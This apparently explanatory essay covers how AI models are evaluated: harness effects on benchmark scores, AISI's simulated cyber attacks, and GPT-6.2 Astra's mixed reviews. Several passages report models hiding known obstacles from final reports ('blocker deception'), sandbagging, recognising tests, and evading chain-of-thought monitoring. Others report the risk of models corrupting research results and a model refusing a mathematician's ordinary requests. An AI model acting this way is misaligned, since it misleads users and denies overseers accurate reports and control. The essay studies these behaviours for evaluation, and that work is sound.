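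François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a reasonable rule for which test setups to allow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any API user could turn on. The Decoder took this as a concession that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

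The developer's own harness is usually closer to what customers get. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in both ChatGPT and Codex. Testing the model without them gives it a worse memory than it has in the products most people use, so the results are little help to someone deciding whether to subscribe.

That argument applies only to customers who use the developer's app. A company that builds its own agent should test the model in the harness it will use, and may get a result that differs from both published scores. Developers can also tune a harness on the test itself. If they keep adjusting it until the model solves a particular set of games, the score will overstate how well the model and harness would do on new games, even if the harness looks general-purpose.

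Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This result is hard to assess. Strands was testing its own product and presumably used the easier public games, so the two scores probably aren't comparable. The official score may also be somewhat low, because a short testing window limited the ARC-AGI-3 runs to high effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Even so, if Strands' result is roughly right, Opus 5 was far more capable at these games than its official score suggested, and the plain harness held it back as well as OpenAI's models.

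Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report both kinds of score with clear labels. This is better than choosing one, because a lead in both harnesses is much stronger evidence of a better model than a lead only in the developer's own harness. If the two rankings differ, customers should give more weight to the one from the harness most like their own.

### Mollick's research paper and role-playing game

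Most reviewers never separate the model from its harness, and for many purposes they don't need to. When Mollick reviewed GPT-5.5 in One Useful Thing, he deliberately tested models, apps and harnesses together on real problems. In one test, he gave Codex hundreds of anonymised data files from his research on crowdfunding in the early 2010s. He had never turned these spreadsheets, statistics files and Word documents into a paper. He asked for a new hypothesis, a sophisticated test of it, and an academic paper with a literature review.

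He then had GPT-5.5 Pro comment on the draft and gave its comments to Codex. He used four prompts in total and edited none of the text. The sources in the literature review were real. He found the hypothesis rather dull and had standard concerns about whether the data could show causation. He wrote that he would have been very happy with the paper as the result of a second-year PhD project.

This is good evidence about the whole system because the task was real, nobody had designed it as a test, and an expert judged the result. For a professor with a lot of old data, it is more useful than a gain of a few points on a benchmark.

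It is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.5 alone. Codex had to open files in several formats, run the statistical software and return the results, and a weaker harness might have failed at any of these. GPT-5.5 Pro reviewed the work, and Mollick thought the results were especially impressive after its comments. Mollick also contributed a large private dataset and the idea of asking for a review. He didn't report giving GPT-5.4 the same job, so readers can't tell how much of the result was new.

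A crossed version of his test would be fairly simple. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would each get the same files in both a newer and an older version of Codex. The same reviewer would comment on every draft, and the second prompt would always be "revise the paper in response to these comments", so that the tester couldn't give one model better advice. An expert in crowdfunding would then rank the papers without knowing which model and Codex version had produced each one. Three papers from each combination would make 12, and reviewers with a launch-day deadline probably don't run this kind of test because that is a lot to read.

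In his other test, Mollick used one prompt to ask Codex to create a new tabletop role-playing game, simulate people playing it, and revise the rules in response. Codex produced an illustrated 101-page PDF with its own fantasy world, tables and rules. Mollick found the setting interesting and thought the rules seemed sensible. The simulated players were also AI, so although they could find rules that contradicted each other, they were unlikely to show whether people would enjoy the game.

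The harness also contributed a great deal to this result. A separate image model drew the illustrations, other tools laid out the pages, and the loop allowed time for revision. In an interface without tools, GPT-5.5 would have answered the same request with a long block of text and might have seemed much less impressive.

The game's flat fiction probably reflects the model itself more than these strengths do. Tools can lay out a page or draw a dragon, but the model writes the prose, and Mollick recognised its habits from other AI writing, including a character called Mara. The harness may still be partly responsible, since the simulated players tested the rules but nobody critiqued the writing. A tester could find out by adding an editor, either a person or another model, and asking for a second draft.

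## Deciding whether a release crosses a safety threshold

Mollick could judge GPT-5.5 and its harness together because he only wanted to know whether they did useful work. Safety evaluators need to know more narrowly whether the model, with the best tools anyone might give it, could help cause a particular kind of severe harm, and its average improvement is a poor guide to that.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If its successor gets each step right 96% of the time, it would complete the attack about 27% of the time. Testing the steps separately would show a gain of only six percentage points, even though the chance of a successful attack would have risen eightfold. A large gain can also be irrelevant to a safety threshold. For example, a model may get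 much better at making slides without bringing anyone closer to a dangerous attack.

Evaluators therefore first define the ability that would worry them, then choose safer tasks to stand in for the dangerous one. They try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, compare the results with those of experts or earlier models, and state how uncertain they still are.

### What counts as crossing

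OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented pathways. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

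The word "amplify" implies a comparison with what people can already do. A model that repeats a dangerous recipe from a common textbook adds little. To measure what a model adds, evaluators would have to compare a group of people given the model with a group given only the usual tools, which takes much longer than running the model alone.

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity requires success against "hardened" targets, but there is no agreed standard for when a network counts as hardened, so two evaluators who agree about everything a model did can still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold.

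Developers also have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. In August 2026, before it had finished testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. This kind of caution makes sense if leaving a Critical model without extra safeguards would do much more harm than adding them to a model that didn't need them. If it would do 20 times as much harm, for example, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is Critical exceeds about 5% (1 ÷ 21).

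Developers may exaggerate a model's danger, since calling it too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Epoch AI describes sceptics who made this complaint about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that launching GPT-5.5 hadn't led to a catastrophe. The benchmark comparison is fair and suggests that the two models deserved similar treatment. The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence, because safeguards may have prevented one, or attackers may not yet have learned to use the model.

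### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real company, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer but need similar skills. For hacking, the simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

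These challenges test skills in isolation, but a real attack requires many of them in the right order. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps but never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus. Leaving out the complete runs is unfair to Mythos, since it removes the newer model's best runs and none of the older model's, but it shows that the average is a poor measure of whether a model can finish. Whether it can finish matters because an attacker who can try ten times needs only one success.

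The results for later models are less consistent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten, one fewer than the original Mythos Preview.

The difference between two and three successes hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

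Three successes establish that the model can complete the attack, but they don't show which of two models is better. Even six successes against three is weak evidence of a difference: if both Mythos checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. This uncertainty matters much more for ranking the models than for deciding whether the attack is now possible.

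A failure can be harder to interpret. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. AISI therefore warned that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. About a month later, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

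AISI concluded from the simulation The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

### Why tests can underestimate a model

Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping and configuring a model so that a test shows what it can do. If evaluators do this badly, a dangerous model can look safe. They may give it poor tools, stop it too early, or leave on a safety filter that blocks the answers they want to measure. They may also lack the time to do it well, as many pre-release testers do.

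The computation budget alone can decide the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. In The Decoder's account of AISI's later results, GPT-4o's progress levels off early, while the newest models' progress climbs steeply past one million tokens. Testing a new model with a limit that was ample for an older one can therefore greatly understate its abilities.

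GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, a harder test that AISI published in December 2026. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If cost is proportional to tokens, that run used about 22 million. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed every attempt with a limit of 10 million tokens, which AISI had used for some runs of older models on The Last Ones.

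Better tools don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the results of honesty or obedience tests too favourable. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may instead become more cautious and do worse.

Evaluators can look in a model's chain of thought for signs that it has noticed a test. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI defined "verbalized metagaming" as reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded or rewarded. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. A model may also notice a test without writing that down. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without verbalizing it.

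GPT-6.2 Astra makes this check less dependable. It was more aware of evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some of OpenAI's tests, better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. Mowshowitz adds that monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But when the only action in an ability test is a wrong answer, the action gives monitors no extra evidence, because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one.

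Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse on a task than it could. A model can show evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, without sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework classed sandbagging as a research category, meaning that it could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If the model does much worse on the dangerous tasks, the cause could be refusal training or sandbagging. Fine-tuning can also reveal a skill that the model was hiding. Neither method is conclusive, but both are more informative than asking the model whether it underperformed on purpose.

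### Zero Energy and the Critical level

By December, AISI had built a much better target than The Last Ones. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted way in. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research systems and left it to work out everything else.

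AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%, so its success was not luck. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

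GPT-6 Astra and Sol had nearly equal Intelligence Index scores in OpenAI's launch table, but Astra completed this attack every time and Sol never did. The result fits OpenAI's own classifications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below both Astra models.

According to Anews, AISI's researchers thought the findings supported the Critical classification for both models. The case for that classification is strong on novelty because the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

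The evidence is weaker that the models carried out a complete attack on a hardened target. A mistake in the network's router let them reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped part of the intended attack. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

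These faults would make the models look more dangerous than they are, while limits on tools and budget would have the opposite effect. AISI thought the models were probably more capable than its tests had shown, and noted that better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, was more cautious about the same model. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But what Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with a Critical rating.

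The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", or tested different targets. OpenAI also had its own evidence from expert-led attacks on hardened browsers, and a success there counts for more than a failure elsewhere. Irregular's scores do point to a limit in evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's individual evasion challenges, almost the same as Sol's 51%, but reached 100% on those in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. A model that can break in but can't stay hidden is much more dangerous to a company that doesn't monitor its network than to one that does. The Critical rating was probably right for deciding on safeguards, but it doesn't measure how the models would do against an alert defender.

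### What outsiders confirmed about GPT-6.2 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it rated the model in each of its three risk categories. The table lists these ratings alongside the outside evidence, most of which comes from Mowshowitz's summary of the system card.

| Category | OpenAI's rating | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | AISI placed it at the frontier, and two weeks later published its 12 successes on Zero Energy. Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. |
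| Biology and chemistry | High | Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. Two experts thought it weak at thinking up threats. |
| AI self-improvement | High | The five tests Mowshowitz lists under this rating are OpenAI's own evaluations. |

Irregular's result doesn't contradict the Critical rating for cybersecurity, because GPT-6 Astra already had that rating and a model can stay at a threshold without improving.

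The biological results are harder to reconcile. On OpenAI's tests, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and made a small net gain at the Critical level. Mowshowitz guesses that it detected it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well, perhaps not by conscious choice. He also sees possible sandbagging in its answers to SecureBio and in some of AISI's work.

One of Sequitur's tests slightly supports this guess. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which the model worked in a simulated laboratory and had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. A model that underperformed only when a task looked dangerous might well do better on this one. But running laboratory work is a different skill from answering questions about biology or inventing threats, so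 a model could really improve at one and not the others. Giving the same model matched harmless and dangerous versions of one task would test the guess much better than comparing these results.

The High rating for AI self-improvement was the main change. No GPT-5.6 model had reached that level in July, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI released to the public. OpenAI used five tests:

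- finding out why some of its own research experiments had failed
- writing code that makes a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model
- improving an already-trained model within a fixed budget
- building machine-learning models for past competitions

The small-model test showed what Mowshowitz calls "a huge jump". He doubts that the five tests give a great picture on their own, but thinks they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. Outsiders can't check that experience, and they can't easily repeat the first two tests, which depend on OpenAI's private research records and its own chip.

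Outside evaluators could test research ability with a machine-learning problem that has no published solution. Suppose a new model found four of the five insights needed to solve it, and its predecessor found two. That would be better evidence of research ability than a score on exam questions, but the models would differ by only two insights on one problem.

Such a test would also give the model a problem that somebody had already chosen and knew to be solvable, but choosing the problem is a large part of a researcher's job. Even a clear win wouldn't show how much the model could speed up a laboratory.

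OpenAI couldn't have settled the self-improvement ratings of its two new models with a general capability score. On its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6.2 Sol was only slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra, yet OpenAI rated Astra High and Sol below that. A customer could reasonably treat the two as near equals, but the difference matters to OpenAI because a model good enough to do its research could also corrupt that research, for example by altering test results or giving misleading accounts of experiments. When it released Astra, OpenAI therefore expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around internal training and evaluation.

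## When testers' experience and the scores disagree

OpenAI thought GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough at AI research to need tighter monitoring, but many of its first testers didn't want to use it. On 17 November 2026, the day of its release, it had both record scores and some of the harshest reviews any OpenAI model had received.

### Record scores and bad reviews

Several of the good scores came from outside OpenAI. The model solved every game in ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, and it tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz collected others, including 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%, and a large lead over Fable 5.2 on GDPx, where most of the model's gains came in science-heavy fields. He was more doubtful about the model's result on TasteVal, which is supposed to measure taste in choosing experiments, because the writer Gwern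 had found serious problems with the test and some of its material may have leaked to the model.

Every's staff reached a very different verdict. "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2," they wrote, and nobody who tried it switched back to it. Mowshowitz called the review the most negative he had seen from them of a frontier model. They considered the model a real step back for writing. Its default designs were strong, but it couldn't vary them, and it stopped too soon when they asked it to build a complete piece of software.

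The team at Every has 30 people, but some may not have tried the model. If all 30 tried it and none loved it, the share of similar people who would love it is probably below 10%. If only ten tried it, the share could be as high as 26%. Even these limits are too low, because colleagues do similar work and hear each other's opinions.

Theo Browne was harsher. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), he called GPT-6.2 Astra the worst model release in OpenAI's history. He had tested it on ts-rust, his attempt to rewrite TypeScript's compiler (the program that checks and translates TypeScript code) in the programming language Rust. He had already spent over $300,000 on tokens for ts-rust. He reported that the model worked on the project for seven days, made no progress, and left the compiler 56% slower.

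These are Browne's own figures and remain unverified. To check them, an outsider would need the code from before and after the run, the programs he used to time it, and several timings of each version. "56% slower" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a ten-second job now takes 56% longer, or 15.6 seconds, or that the compiler does 56% less work per second, in which case the job takes 22.7 seconds.

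Browne also praised the model as an excellent code reviewer that caught problems other models missed, world-class at 3D work and games, and absurdly good at using a computer. He even thought its code had improved markedly. This list is much more useful to someone choosing a model than the insult that made the headlines.

Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 basically unusable and refused to review it further. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (September 2026), he had written that GPT-6 Astra "won me back". He had made that model his default for almost everything except his most ambitious projects, so he can't simply have disliked OpenAI's models. He had especially liked Astra's plain English and its understanding of what he wanted, but since he wouldn't elaborate on GPT-6.2, readers can't tell which of these qualities he thought it had lost. Mollick, who had been enthusiastic about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,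 also criticized GPT-6.2.

新智元 also reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's engineers had switched from Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol Ultrafast for their daily work. Nobody has confirmed this. If it's true, the engineers may simply have wanted faster answers.

### The people who liked it

Users with hard mathematical and scientific problems were often much happier. In the reactions Mowshowitz gathered, Chris Fong wrote that the model had finished a maths project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another user reported that it could prove hard results that Opus could not, and Padraig X. Lamont wrote that it had quickly made much more progress than Fable on logic-heavy problems. Someone who studies the internal workings of AI models found that it consistently fixed mistakes Opus had introduced.

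Fong's report is the most informative of these because his project had a definite goal that another strong model had failed to reach. But GPT-6.2 Astra may have had an advantage, since it could start from two months of earlier work. A fairer test would give both models the project as it was before either had worked on it.

These reports are as unverified as Browne's, and most are only a sentence or two long. Mowshowitz judged the overall feedback mostly negative. His collection can't show what share of all users liked the model, because people with strong opinions are more likely to post them.

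Some ordinary users were pleased as well. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT’s new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a mother of three describes asking for a website to organise her family, with a calendar, a chore tracker, and a meal planner that writes the shopping list. In about 15 minutes, she had a site that she said she would actually use.

On launch day, Sam Altman wrote that the new models were very smart but that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", and promised to prioritise this in later releases. His admission deserves more weight than his praise because he had a commercial reason to leave it out. After that admission, it is also hard to argue that the critics had all used the model badly.

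### Different tasks

The disagreement arose partly because the reviewers and the benchmarks covered different kinds of work. A game in ARC-AGI-3 ends when the player completes it, and a proof is finished when every step follows. Building Browne's compiler and Every's apps required a long series of decisions about what to do next, with no complete description of a good result. A model could easily get better at games and proofs without getting better at such open-ended work.

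The coding results support this explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's coding-agent score was about the same as GPT-6 Astra's, so programmers who noticed no improvement agreed with the measurement closest to their own work. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing their reviews with scores for robotics and mathematics.

Very long coding runs had also gone wrong before GPT-6.2. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes a weekend in September when he set GPT-6 Astra to work on a new version of the programming language Python. The model was free to organise the work, keep notes, and start subagents (copies that work on parts of a job). After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had written a lot of code but delivered "absolutely nothing of value". Ronacher still called the model incredibly impressive.

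His experience was so similar to Browne's that Browne's failed run is weak evidence of a decline between the two models. To check for one, Browne would need to give the older model, GPT-6 Astra, the same compiler and instructions and another seven days. If it also failed, he would have found a very expensive weakness that both models share.

But different tasks can't explain the whole reaction. These reviewers were angry or disappointed, and a flat score alone should have left them indifferent. Every's reviewers liked GPT-6 Astra's writing in September but thought its successor's was worse. Shumer went from recommending one model to rejecting the next in under 11 weeks. Either the new model was worse than the old one at something they cared about, or their expectations had risen faster than the models' abilities.

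### Obstacles missing from the report

OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users about obstacles it met during its work. For example, a model that can't open one of 12 repair records might present its summary as complete instead of telling the user that it covers only 11. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which discusses this problem under "blocker deception", reports that GPT-6.2 Astra left a known obstacle out of its final response in 22.28% of tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra.

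Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test was small. A difference of 11 points would be more than four standard errors with 400 separate tasks per model, but only about two with 100.

The practical effect depends heavily on how often a user's tasks run into obstacles. The table shows how many of the reports that mention no obstacle would come from tasks that had one, assuming that the test rates also apply in ordinary use and that the models never report an obstacle that doesn't exist.

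| Share of tasks that meet an obstacle | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 14% | 25% |

Users with routine requests would hardly notice the decline, but for those with difficult projects, one in four clean-looking reports would be wrong about something important. They would have to check every report to find the wrong ones, and could reasonably feel that a cleverer model had made more work for them. A benchmark that scores only the finished file wouldn't detect the problem, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model disclosed that something was missing.

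The test rates may not match ordinary use, though, because OpenAI builds such tests to provoke a known kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often think about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also reports that models with better test results tended to behave better in real use. The study covered warnings, not obstacles, but if the same pattern holds here, the ranking of the two Astra models is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

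Poor reporting by the model would explain why it could feel worse to work with when its coding scores were flat. But whether this led to the bad reviews is still conjecture. Every's complaints were about writing, design and stopping too soon, and more honest reporting wouldn't have improved the model's prose. To test the connection, reviewers could go back through their saved sessions, count the obstacles the model failed to mention, and see whether the reviewers whose sessions had the most omissions gave the worst verdicts.

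### Stopping early and asking first

Every's complaint that the model stopped too soon fits OpenAI's own description of it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI warned developers the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For work that can run unattended, OpenAI recommends describing the finished result and specifying which decisions need the user. It also suggests telling the model to make reasonable, easily reversed assumptions and keep going.

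The same habit may have contributed to both the worse review and a better score elsewhere. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in results that Mowshowitz reproduced, gave the model 37.6% for alignment, about four times the previous best score. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. A hospital would want a model to ask before changing a patient's record, but a programmer who left it to build an app overnight would be annoyed to find a question waiting in the morning.

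That 37.6% is consistent with the system card, because a model can improve at either asking permission before an action or admitting afterwards that something went wrong, while getting worse at the other. Both behaviours appear under "alignment", so a customer has to look at the individual tests.

Early stopping wasn't new either. Peter Yang had complained in Creator Economy that GPT-6 Astra had less drive to get things done than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Ronacher thought GPT-6 Astra was relentless about finishing tasks. Their instructions and tools probably account for part of this disagreement. Browne reported a seven-day run, which doesn't fit with early stopping unless his harness kept restarting a model that had stopped. Early stopping therefore explains one of Every's complaints well but the general reaction poorly.

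### Old prompts in a new model

Reviewers may also have used the new model in ways that suited its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra tended to give detailed, formatted answers, while OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than its earlier models. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". Someone who had saved that instruction for the old model could get answers from the new one that were too short to be useful.

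After long tasks, the model may also leave abbreviations and jargon from its private reasoning in the final answer. OpenAI suggests asking for a response that makes sense to someone who hasn't followed the work. This would help, but users had not always needed to ask. Shumer had praised GPT-6 Astra for answering him in plain English.

Some third-party tools could have performed worse because, from GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's API discards the model's saved reasoning if a tool edits earlier parts of the conversation. A coding program that trims old messages to save space might therefore remove the model's record of why it chose its approach. The effect could be large, since lost reasoning had badly reduced OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Whether it affected any of the reviewers is unknown.

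The successful website in Tom's Guide slightly supports the idea that prompts mattered. The writer's prompt closely matched OpenAI's advice. She described the finished site in detail, told the model to make reasonable design decisions without asking questions, and asked it to list anything it couldn't verify. But a family organiser is much easier to build than a compiler, so her success doesn't show that the prompt made the difference. Every could test this by giving its failed builds back to the model with instructions like hers.

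If unfamiliarity were the main problem, opinions should improve as people learn how to use the model. Mowshowitz still found mostly negative feedback on Black Friday, ten days after the launch. That counts a little against this explanation, though ten days is a short time to change habits.

One mathematician in his collection did change his mind, but he credited what he called a simple update by OpenAI. Before it, he had found the model basically unusable because it refused his requests; afterward, he found it good. If he was right about the cause, which his recollection alone can't establish, the launch-day reviews described a product that had already changed for some users.

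### Training towards what graders reward

Training could have caused the tendency to please AI judges that Mowshowitz suspected in the model. During reinforcement learning, a developer may use another AI model to score the answers. If that grader gives a confident report a higher score than one that admits a failure, training will reward the model for hiding failures. If it gives higher scores to a certain page layout, the model may learn to produce that layout every time. This could explain both the obstacles missing from the model's reports and Every's complaint that its designs never varied.

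Graders' tastes can't explain most of the independent gains. The model either reaches a game's final level or it doesn't. The hackers' test that it passed 12 times out of 12 was just as hard to pass by pleasing a grader. Mathematicians who checked its proofs could judge whether they were correct, not just whether they looked convincing. So even if OpenAI's graders gave the model bad habits, it must also have improved at tasks where pleasing a grader doesn't help.

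OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to settle the question, but outsiders could still test whether AI judges favor the new model more than people do. They could collect answers to the same 100 requests from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, then have both AI judges and people choose between each pair without seeing the models' names. If the AI judges chose the new model 65% of the time and the people chose it 45% of the time, that would be good evidence that the model suits AI judges better than it suits people. It wouldn't show that OpenAI's training caused the difference, because AI judges may share their preferences with many models for other reasons.

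The explanations rest on different evidence. The difference in tasks is well supported. OpenAI measured the decline in reporting, but how much that decline contributed to the reviews is a guess. OpenAI's advice confirms that the model sometimes pauses, but not how often this spoiled a reviewer's work. The explanations based on outdated prompts and grader-driven training remain guesses until someone runs the comparisons.

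### How developers misjudged their own speed

The critics could also be mistaken about what they experienced. The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI tools comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. It then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

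The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, and the developers would think it had taken about 80.

Such a large mistake is easier to understand because each developer did a given task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Typing less may also feel like working faster, even if the saved time goes into writing prompts, waiting and correcting the result. A reviewer who builds an app with a new model has the same problem, because they don't see how long it would have taken with the old one.

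The 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they already understood, so it is not a valid estimate of how GPT-6.2 Astra affects a programmer's speed.

The trial also doesn't justify dismissing the model's critics. The developers in the trial were too favourable to AI, whereas Every, Browne and Shumer criticised this model. The trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much time they save, but not that they misjudge whether prose is dull or a program runs. Every's statement that nobody switched back describes what people did, which is harder to get wrong than an estimate of time saved. The trial gives a better reason to doubt claims such as "this model doubled my output".

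METR tried to update the result with newer tools but ran into a different difficulty. In February 2026, it estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and newly recruited developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect on how long tasks took.

METR considered these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who was willing to take part. When a developer runs several agents at once, it's also unclear how much time to count toward each task.

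When developers withhold tasks, AI probably looks less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not change the other five. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the average saving on the remaining seven is 14%, however carefully they are timed.

METR thought that developers were probably getting more of a speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were weak evidence of how much more. Since even a large trial could not measure the increase well, a reviewer's recollections shouldn't be expected to settle how large it was.

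### A verdict that can change

Testers can reduce both problems by recording what they expect before they have used the model much, then measuring their finished work over several weeks. The housing association employee who tested a new model on old complaints could do this with her ordinary cases.

On launch day, the tester writes down a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, rather than a general verdict like "This model is amazing." She might predict that the new model will cut the average time for a reply from 16 minutes to 11, that she will throw away one draft in ten, and that she will still want to use it in six weeks.

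She first decides whether each new complaint belongs in the comparison. If it does, she flips a coin to choose the old model or the new one. This order stops her from keeping awkward cases away from a model she dislikes. If the flip assigns a complaint to the new model and she gives up on the model halfway, all the time she spends on that complaint still counts towards the new model's average, which would otherwise omit its worst failures. She can leave urgent complaints out of the comparison, as long as she does so before flipping the coin.

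She measures the time from opening the complaint to having a reply ready to send. This includes writing the prompt, checking and correcting the draft, and starting again, but not time she spends on something else while the model runs. She also notes each obstacle missing from the model's output. A few weeks later, she checks whether any tenant wrote back because the reply was wrong, since a quick reply that causes a second complaint doesn't save time.

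The correction time can reverse her first impression:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on each draft | 12 | 8 |
| Drafts she has to throw away | 10% | 25% |
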